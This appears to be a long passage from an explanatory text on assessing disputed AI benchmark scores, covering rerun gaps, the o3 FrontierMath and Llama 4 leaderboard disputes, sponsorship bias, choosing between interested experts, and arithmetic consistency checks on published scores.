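| 30 | 10.3 points | 29 points |
| 198 | 4.0 points | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 5 points |

Paired comparisons and repeated answers can make a test more sensitive without new questions. In Miller's example of a paired comparison with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Miller's calculation contains a small slip, and the correct values are 12.9 and 6.8.)

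To show that two models perform nearly the same, researchers must first decide how large a difference would matter. They then need a test precise enough for the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within that limit in either direction. If a hospital considers a difference of 5 points important, an interval from −2 to +3 would support treating the models as equal, but one from −12 to +32 would be too wide to tell.

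Two studies can be consistent even when only one finds a statistically significant difference. Suppose one study finds that model A leads model B by 6 points and another finds a lead of 3 points, each with a standard error of 2.4 points. Only the first result is significant. But the two estimates differ by 3 points, and the standard error of that difference is 3.4 points, so chance could easily explain the gap.

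## Gaps between reported results and independent reruns

When nobody can rerun a disputed test, earlier reruns of similar tests can show how much a second team's score usually differs from the published one. Readers can then judge whether the disputed gap is ordinary or needs a special explanation.

### Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark with 198 questions, with scores from its own tests. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Seven had published their own scores. Mistral had not, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral endorsed.

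| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
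| Mistral Large (third party's score) | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But with standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, the test could only detect published scores that were too high by about 4 to 6 points or more.

The standard error is also too large for this comparison, because it includes variation from the choice of questions, and both sides used the same 198. None of the eight differences in the table exceeds one standard error, which suggests the same problem. If the standard errors were the right size for the comparison, about a third of the differences would exceed one standard error, and there would be only about a 5% chance that none of the eight did.

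The direction of the differences is more informative. Six of the seven scores that developers reported are higher than Epoch AI's, and developers' scores are 1.1 points higher on average across all seven. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six of the seven would differ in the same direction about one time in eight. A t-test, which also uses the sizes of the differences, gives a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.1 points for the average, narrowly excluding zero. With only seven models, a small excess is plausible but not established.

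Even if developers' scores really were one point higher than Epoch AI's, that would not show that developers exaggerate. Epoch AI runs each model at its default temperature with no standing instructions, and a developer may know settings that suit its model better. Gaps could also be larger elsewhere, since the comparison covers only one benchmark and one model per developer. The unexplained ten-point gap for an earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet was on the same benchmark.

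### Small mathematics models

Reruns of academic work on small models gave much worse results. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested models that other teams had trained further to improve their mathematics. They ran every model with the same software on the same type of rented machine, tuned each model's settings, and averaged ten runs on the smaller benchmarks. Many of the published gains shrank or disappeared.

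The OpenRS project, for example, reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. In the rerun, the three OpenRS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on one of these benchmarks, AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. The model they started from scored 28.7%. The largest gain in the rerun was 2.6 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so chance could easily explain it.

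Some claims held up. DeepScaleR, another model trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point, scored 37.0%, a gain of more than three standard errors. Models trained on worked solutions also kept their advantage over their starting models. These results show that the common setup could detect real improvements.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured how much the scores moved when the model stayed the same:

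- Changing only the random seed moved scores on AIME'24 by up to 15 points.
- Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing another setting that limits the choice of words moved them by up to 8.
- Running one OpenRS model on five computer clusters with different hardware produced differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24, even after averaging over several seeds.
- Switching between two common software packages left one model's score at 26.6% but lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%.

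These results differ so much from Epoch AI's for several reasons. One question is worth half a point on GPQA Diamond and 3.3 points on AIME'24. The claims also differed. Epoch AI checked a finished model's score, whereas the mathematics papers claimed that a training method had raised a score. Noise of this size can easily hide a gain of a few points.

The original teams also tested under different conditions. Some ran a model once and others averaged 64 runs, and the maximum answer length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. If a team takes the starting model's score from a paper that used less favourable settings, any gain from the better settings looks like an effect of training. Epoch AI had fewer such choices to make for most of its models because the developer or a hosting company supplied the hardware and software.

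The right base rate therefore depends on the kind of test. A gap of one to three points is ordinary for a leading model on a few hundred short questions, but even ten points may mean little for a small model on 30 problems. The invented medical test, with 200 questions, is closer to GPQA Diamond, where the largest gap was 2.8 points, so a gap of 15 points is far outside the expected range.

### Tracing a mismatch to its cause

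Overall scores can reveal a large gap without showing its source. For example, the model LLaMA 65B once scored 63.7% on MMLU with one harness and 48.8% with another. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) used item-level results to trace such differences. They reran three older open models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public testing project at Stanford, and compared the new scores with HELM's published ones question by question.

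On one benchmark, the published record contained only empty answers from the model Pythia-6.9B, all of which HELM scored as zero. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop, so it discarded the text. The rerun used different software to run the model and recorded answers that were not empty, with scores that were low but above zero. The published zero was therefore not evidence about the model's ability to reason.

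On another benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if two product listings describe the same item, the rerun was not comparable with the original. Both runs used 1,000 examples with the same identification numbers, but none of the examples matched. A different version of a data-processing library had put the rows of a table in a different order, so the same random seed selected different pairs of products. Anyone who matched the results by identification number would have compared answers to different questions.

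Chance probably explains a third mismatch. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the published and new scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. HELM's instructions for this test use a high temperature, so the models' answers vary between runs. If a model has the same chance p of answering each question correctly, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is about 92% when p = 0.04. Real questions vary in difficulty, and the two sides had saved different numbers of answers, but an unchanged model could produce roughly this level of agreement.

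Batzner and colleagues could not determine the cause of some smaller disagreements, mostly for Pythia. Still, the larger mismatches show that a rerun's results can differ from the original's because of a fault in either one, or even when neither is at fault.

### The dispute over o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known gap between a developer's score and a rerun is on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished math problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI announced on 20 December that its new o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%.

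OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April. On 18 April, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%, as Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported. The two tests differed in nearly every respect:

| | OpenAI's test | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |
| Model | Prerelease version of o3 | Released version of o3 |
| Questions | 180, according to Epoch AI | 290 |
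| Harness | OpenAI's own | Epoch AI's own |
| Computing effort | Very high | Lower, with a fixed limit per problem |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more compute or a different set of problems. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's test and could not say which of these mattered, but it did not accuse OpenAI of misreporting.

OpenAI says the two scores come from different systems. At the announcement, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the score of over 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model did a great deal of computing on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* adds that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched what Epoch AI later found. After the release, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the public version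 for cost, speed and everyday usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

The gap is about four standard errors, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain it. The change of questions probably can't explain all of it either. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If nearly all of the 180 were still among the 290, a model that solved those 45 and failed every added problem would have scored 16%, well above 10%. In that case, the model, the harness or the computing effort must also have contributed.

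Another tester's results support OpenAI's statement that the model had changed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores for both versions on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles. The prerelease version scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with much more, while the released version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model and that customers could not buy the amount of computing used for the prerelease version. But OpenAI had trained the prerelease version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, so the drop in scores may overstate the general difference between the versions.

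Epoch AI's harness may also have lowered the released model's score. In November 2025, Epoch AI increased the number of tokens a model could read and write per problem tenfold, to a million, because models were increasingly reaching the limit. The limit that April must have been about 100,000 tokens, unless Epoch AI made an unrecorded change in between. There is no evidence of how often o3 reached it.

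A similar gap had already appeared for a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported 32%, while Epoch AI measured 11% (*Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*). Epoch AI again pointed to differences in the harness, the computing effort and the questions, but said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods. Two large gaps in the same direction suggest a lasting difference between the two organizations' test setups rather than an accident in one run.

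### OpenAI's access to the questions

The dispute was more heated because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and has access to them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it published the explanation, after OpenAI had announced its score.

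Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for openness. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

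Critics in that discussion replied that outsiders could not check a verbal promise. They also argued that a developer can benefit from a private benchmark without training on it, by repeatedly testing versions of a model and keeping the best scorer. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, personally believed that the 25% score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen.

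Access to the answers could have raised OpenAI's score, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The released o3 scored only about 10% on a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI mostly had, so it had clearly not memorised most of them. This is weaker evidence about the prerelease version, which was a different model. Comparing scores on the 50 reserved problems with scores on the rest would be a better test, but still a rough one, because the standard error on 50 problems is about 6 points for a model that solves a quarter of them.

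Both scores also come from a question set that contained many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, including a set of very hard ones added after the o3 dispute. Since the two tests probably shared many problems, these errors are unlikely to explain much of the gap. But they mean that neither 25% nor 10% accurately measures the share of sound problems o3 could solve.

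Epoch AI's 10% score better indicates what a customer could expect from the released o3 in a similar setup. OpenAI's 25% score is evidence of what a prerelease model could do with far more computing, but it is weaker evidence than a confirmed score because nobody outside OpenAI repeated that test. Epoch AI's rerun did not refute the 25% score, since it used a different model, amount of computing and harness.

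### What a failed rerun proves

The sociologist Harry Collins described a general form of this problem in *Changing Order* (1985). When a phenomenon is new, scientists judge whether an experiment is good by whether it gives the correct result, but they need a good experiment to find out what the correct result is. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. A failed replication therefore does not settle a dispute by itself, because the original scientist can always answer that the second experiment was badly done.

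Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Around 1970, the American physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars. Other teams built similar detectors and found nothing. Either Weber's result was an error or the other teams had poor detectors, and nobody could tell a good detector from a poor one without first knowing whether strong waves were arriving. Weber had answers to his critics' technical objections. Collins argued that no experimental result could force scientists to agree, so they ended the dispute by social negotiation.

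Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied in the 1990s that scientists had better grounds for rejecting Weber's result. They could test the detectors without knowing whether gravitational waves were arriving, by sending pulses of known energy into the bars, and the critics' detectors registered these pulses. When Weber objected that his method of analysis suited real waves better, some critics applied it to their own data and still found nothing. They also found that a programming error in his work had produced false signals, and that he had once reported simultaneous signals from two detectors whose records were about four hours apart.

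Collins reasonably answered that the pulse check assumes an artificial pulse resembles a real wave closely enough. Franklin's reply still depends on that assumption, but it replaces a circular argument with a narrower question that scientists can investigate. Franklin also relies on several independent checks, so the case against Weber did not depend on the pulses alone.

Testers of AI models can check their setup by first reproducing a result that nobody disputes. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) did this in *CARE-MH* with benchmarks of mental health support, in which one language model grades another's replies. On MentalBench, they first used the original grading model and the same tested models, and their scores nearly matched the published ones. When they had to substitute newer versions of some tested models, some scores moved by more than a point. Since the same setup had just reproduced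 the published results, the substituted models are a more likely cause than an error in the rerun.

They could not do this on a third benchmark, MentalChat16K, because the companies had withdrawn the original grading models. The newer graders gave lower scores to identical replies, especially for empathy and active listening. A team that saw only the lower totals could have mistaken a stricter grader for a failed replication.

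Reproducing a known result is good evidence that a tester can be trusted on a disputed one only if the two results are similar. Epoch AI's close agreement with developers on GPQA Diamond shows that it can run short science questions properly. It is much weaker evidence about FrontierMath, where the model writes and runs code over many steps. Epoch AI's FrontierMath score for o3-mini was also far below OpenAI's, so it had not reproduced a comparable OpenAI result before it tested o3. In the retest of the mathematics models, the known and disputed results were more similar. The setup that found no gain for OpenRS did find one for DeepScaleR on the same benchmark and from the same starting model.

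A useful check can also include a model that is expected to score poorly. A harness that marks nearly everything as correct would still reproduce a strong model's high score, so only a weak model's result would expose the fault.

In the invented medical dispute, suppose the team that reported 71% had also tested a second model on the same questions and got 80%, close to the 81% that several other teams had published for it. A broken answer key or a general marking fault would then be unlikely to explain the 71%. A problem specific to the disputed model, such as a reply format that the marking program could not read, would still be possible. If the second model had instead scored 66%, again about 15 points below the published figure, the team's own setup would be the first thing to suspect.

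## Incentives and selective reporting

A tester with a sound setup can still mislead readers by choosing which results to publish. Readers can account for this by asking how likely the same report would be if its claim were false. This works better than ignoring all interested parties, which would leave little evidence because almost everyone who publishes a capability finding stands to gain or lose from it.

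### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same report if the claim is false. A reader multiplies their earlier odds for the claim by this ratio to get the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a developer announces that its new model performs "at expert level" in medicine, and a reader had thought this as likely to be true as false. If it is true, the developer will almost certainly announce it. If it is false, the developer can probably still find some medical test on which the model matches experts. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

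| Event | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer announces success | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Developer announces nothing | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Tester with no stake reports success | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |

The developer's announcement is very weak evidence that the model has the capability, because the developer would have made it whether or not the model did. Silence from the same developer would be much stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability.

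None of this assumes that the developer lies. The 80% is high because "expert level" is so vague that many different results could support it. If the developer instead claimed 86% on a named set of 200 questions and published every answer, it would have far less room to choose which results to report. If that reduced the 80% to 10%, the developer's report would have a ratio of 9.5, slightly better than the outsider's.

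### The best of many attempts

Selective reporting can produce a false success even when every test is honest. If a developer tests several equally good versions of a model, chance will put some scores above the true value and some below, and the highest is nearly always too high. When the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the best score exceeds the true one by this much on average:

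| Number of attempts | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors |
| 10 | 1.54 standard errors |
| 27 | 2.0 standard errors |
| 50 | 2.25 standard errors |

A single version has a 97.5% chance of scoring less than 1.96 standard errors above its true value. The chance that all 27 versions do so is 0.975²⁷, or about 50%. So about half the time, the best of 27 equally good versions would look significantly better than it is.

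If the true score in the invented medical dispute were 71%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, the best of 27 versions would average about 77%, still far below 86%. On a 30-question test, the standard error would be 8.3 points and the best of 27 would average about 88%, so selection alone could explain the whole gap between 71% and 86%. If all the versions answer the same questions, their errors are partly shared, so these averages are upper limits.

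When versions also differ in quality, as they usually do, part of the winner's lead is real. If true ability and chance contribute equally to the variation in scores, half of the lead will remain on a retest, on average.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. The launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. This put Maverick in second place, but the post attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which Meta did not release.

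LMArena, as the leaderboard's operator was then called, published more than 2,000 of the paired answers. The experimental version's replies were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It dropped to fifth after an adjustment for length and formatting. LMArena then tested the version that people could download, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Many models had nearly equal scores, so the drop in rank exaggerates the drop in score. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

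Other testers got mixed results from the released models. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* reports that Maverick solved only 16% of the 225 tasks in the aider polyglot coding benchmark. On questions about stories of 120,000 tokens, Maverick scored 28.1%, against 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did better on standard tests. Artificial Analysis placed it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release. Scout's early results were weak partly because of how its answers were marked. Its score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 36 to 43 when the firm began to accept answers worded "The best answer is A".

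An unverified anonymous post alleged that Meta's managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the training data. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the models' uneven quality to hosting services that had not yet set them up properly. Meta would probably have denied the allegation whether or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence. Epoch AI's rerun of GPQA Diamond, which came within three points of Meta's figure, cannot settle the matter either, because a model that had memorised the questions would do well both times.

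In January 2026, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His account supports the complaint about the leaderboard but not the allegation about training data, so he and Al-Dahle do not contradict each other.

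People seldom admit to a fault on their own side that did not exist, so a statement against interest is usually strong evidence. LeCun's is weaker than most because he was leaving to start a company built on a rival approach, and he had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes. Meta's own launch post is better evidence because it names the experimental version. LeCun's remark adds only the suggestion that Meta did the same on other benchmarks, which he did not identify.

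### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, plus 16 on the site's image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Developers could test versions under anonymous labels, withdraw those they did not want and publish only the score of the version they chose.

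The two sides disagree about how much this raises a score. In one part of their paper, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions, but in another they report about 50 points for twenty. Arena, as the operator now calls itself, replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. In its own analysis, it found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

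The best-of-many calculation gives a rough check on how much selection alone can raise a score. On the usual leaderboard scale, a model's score after v votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 347/√v points. With 3,000 votes that is 6.3 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would gain about 14 points, close to Arena's figure. With 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires, the best of 27 would gain about 22 points, enough to win 53% of votes against an equally good model. Gains of 50 or 100 points are possible only if the versions really differ.

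Arena is right that new votes after release remove the part of the score gain due to chance. The part due to real differences between versions remains, but the developer deserves it if it releases the winning version and readers want to know what voters like. Meta, however, released a different version of Llama 4 from the one on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap. They do, and the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But a developer who enters two copies and discards the lower score gains about 6 points on average from luck alone.

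Another disagreement comes from whether "open models" includes those with only open weights. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Singh and colleagues report 8.9% of the data for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with open weights only, a total of 38.6%.

Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which had entered its own models and believed Arena was showing them to voters too rarely. They disclose this. According to Contrary Research's *LMArena*, Arena started as an academic side project and is now a company. It relies on developers to supply models before release.

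Arena has since tightened some rules. The April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score published before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, and marks scores from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several private versions and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time, but a later version of the policy contains neither rule. Readers of the leaderboard therefore still cannot tell how many versions a developer tested to get a score, but they can wait until the score is no longer preliminary.

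### Who gains from which result

Developers can select benchmarks as well as versions. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers 231 benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted in 2025. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Some of this variety is reasonable, since coding models and image models need different tests. But readers still cannot see how a model did on the benchmarks its developer left out.

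Outside evaluators may depend on the companies they judge. For example, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. A tester who needs early access to models also has a reason to avoid offending developers. Benchmark sellers also have a stake in the results. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, among the private evaluators that hide some or all of their testing process. Scale AI also sells training data to developers, and its chief executive moved to Meta in 2025 as part of a $14 billion deal. A seller gains when its customers' models score well, but also when older benchmarks look broken and models still fail its new one.

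AI firms benefit from their rivals' failures. Academics and journals benefit from surprising results, and a paper showing that a famous model fails at something a child can do will attract more readers than one showing that it works as expected. This favours reports of failure, although a claim that AI outperforms doctors can bring a journal just as much attention.

### A US agency's test of a Chinese model

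Government testers have interests too, especially when they judge a foreign competitor. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. By DeepSeek's figures, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, but CAISI placed it near GPT-5, which was eight months old.

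The two sides did not disagree about the scores they had in common. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond to check its setup. The conflict came from the choice of benchmarks, as CAISI's results show:

| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% |
| | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
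| | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% |
| | PortBench | 44% | 60% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 46% | 63% |
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model matches or beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but falls well behind on the last three benchmarks, none of which DeepSeek's report featured. That omission is not evidence of concealment, because CAISI built PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond itself, and PortBench is not public.

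CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well. It could still have chosen benchmarks that it expected to favour American models. Its weighting also matters, because each of the five fields counts equally and two of them have only one benchmark each. Opus 4.6 leads by 7.7 points when the scores in the table are averaged by field and by 4.8 when they are averaged by benchmark, so the weighting accounts for only part of the lead. CAISI also estimated the cybersecurity score from only part of the test.

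CAISI reported some findings that an agency trying to belittle DeepSeek would have left out. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A fair reading is that V4 Pro was close to the best American models on well-known science and mathematics tests and some months behind on newer kinds of tasks. The eight-month figure depends on CAISI's mix of tests.

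### Doctors and autonomous AI

Professions also judge technology that might replace them. In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. After reviewing articles published since January 2024, they argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do some medical work alone by 2030.

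Their most contested claim is that a supervising doctor would make such a system worse. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. If a doctor corrects four of its ten errors but wrongly overrules six of its 90 right answers, the number of right answers falls to 88. To improve on this AI, the doctor must overrule wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of right ones. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Emanuel expects doctors to do more harm than good when they overrule a better system.

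John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), rejected the essay's conclusion. According to *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* (Landymore, 2026), he objected that some of the studies were simulations instead of blinded experiments and that others pointed the opposite way. One of the latter found that most patients struggled to get the expertise they needed from a chatbot. Whyte also argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, and he told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

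Whyte leads an organisation of doctors and would very likely have objected to any such essay, so the AMA's disagreement alone is almost no evidence about whether the essay is right. An investor's enthusiasm for autonomous AI is equally weak evidence. Their arguments are better evidence because readers can check them, for example by looking up whether a cited study used real patients or written cases. If most of the studies used written cases, both the 90% in the calculation above and the harm done by a supervising doctor are uncertain for a clinic. Whyte's point about simulations therefore weakens the essay's forecast, but it does not show that doctors improve the AI's decisions.

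*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* gives another reason for caution, drawn from quality improvement in medicine. Researchers in that field distinguish how well staff carry out each step of care from what happens to the patients, because better performance at five tasks may not produce healthier patients.

### How much sponsorship distorts results

The best measurements of how conflicts of interest affect published findings come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined studies that had compared company-sponsored tests of drugs and medical devices with other tests. It included 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored research reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other research (95% confidence interval 1.17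 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 of 100 independent trials favoured a treatment, about 76 of 100 sponsored trials would.

If the sponsored products were no better than the others, about a fifth of the favourable sponsored results would be due to sponsorship. But they may have been better, since companies may pay mostly for trials they expect to succeed. Still, the estimate suggests that sponsored findings deserve less weight but shouldn't be dismissed. The conclusions of sponsored studies deserve even less weight than their results, because the two agreed less often than in other studies.

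Lundh and colleagues found that the usual checks of a trial's quality did not explain the difference. A company can run a careful trial that is still designed to favour its drug, for instance by comparing it with a weak alternative. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways bias can enter, including the analysis of the data and favourable wording in the conclusions.

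This bias probably runs in the same direction in AI, but the figure of 1.27 does not apply. An AI developer can repeat a test in an afternoon and keep the best result, which is much harder with a trial that takes years and that the company may have had to register in advance. But outsiders can often test a released model within days, so reporting a false score on a standard benchmark is risky. The evidence on AI so far fits both points. On GPQA Diamond, developers' scores were only about one point above Epoch AI's. The larger distortions with Llama 4 and DeepSeek came from choosing which model version or benchmarks to show.

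### Choosing between interested experts

Having a stake in a result does not make the result wrong. DeepSeek had a strong incentive to report a high GPQA score, and the score was right. Incentives should affect only how much a reader trusts a claim on the claimant's word, and they matter less as other people check the claim. A computer-verified proof is equally good whether it comes from the model's seller or from a critic.

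Readers who cannot check a claim themselves face the same problem as a layperson choosing between two experts who disagree. The philosopher Goldman (2001) analysed this problem in *Experts* and proposed five kinds of evidence for making the choice.

1. The arguments that each expert gives. A layperson may not be able to judge the premises but can notice whether one side answers the other's objections.
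2. The agreement of other experts. This counts only so far as they judge independently. A follower who would repeat the leader's view whether it was true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing.
3. The judgement of people who can assess the experts, for example through credentials.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their track records. A layperson who cannot follow an astronomer's calculation can still see whether the predicted eclipse took place.

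In the dispute over autonomous medical AI, the fourth test favours neither side, since both have something to gain. The second helps little, because many doctors share the AMA's interest and many AI developers share the investor's. The first is more useful, because Emanuel's side needs to answer Whyte's objection about simulations and can do so by naming studies with real patients. There will be a track record to judge once forecasts, such as the essay's prediction for 2030, can be compared with results.

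*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that such tests reliably lead a layperson to a better justified belief. An expert can sound responsive without being right, and both sides may have equal credentials. This objection is serious when all the evidence is technical, and a reader may then do best to suspend judgement. But disputes about AI often depend on facts that require no expertise. For example, anyone who read Meta's launch post closely could see that the leaderboard score belonged to an experimental version.

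## Checking a result without running the test again

Readers who cannot repeat a test can still check parts of it. They can check the arithmetic on the published score, read the tester's records, examine what the model produced, rely on a reviewer who saw private evidence, or verify a technical proof. Each check covers less than a rerun would.

### Arithmetic on the published score

The simplest check needs only the score and the number of questions. Nick Brown and James Heathers developed it for psychology in *The GRIM Test* (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means"). An average of whole numbers can take only certain values. If 20 people each give a rating in whole points, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. Of the 71 recent articles that Brown and Heathers could test, 36 contained at least one impossible average. They obtained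 the data behind nine articles and found a reporting error in every one.

The test works for benchmarks that count each answer as simply right or wrong:

1. Multiply the score by the number of questions.
2. Take the whole numbers just below and just above the result.
3. Divide each by the number of questions and round as the report does. If neither gives the published score, a single run on that many questions did not produce it.

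OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond, but no whole number of correct answers out of the benchmark's 198 questions gives that score. 169 correct answers would be 85.4%, and 170 would be 85.9%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs, since 509 correct answers out of 594 over three runs is 85.7%. Or it may have left out two questions, since 168 out of 196 is also 85.7%. A single majority vote on each question would not explain the score, because the total would still be a whole number out of 198.

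The mismatch shows that the report left out a detail, such as averaging over several runs, which makes a score more reliable. It is not a sign of fraud. Of the eight published scores that Epoch AI compared with its own, only the 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro could come from a single run on 198 questions. That match may be a coincidence, since about one in five scores with one decimal place would fit by chance.

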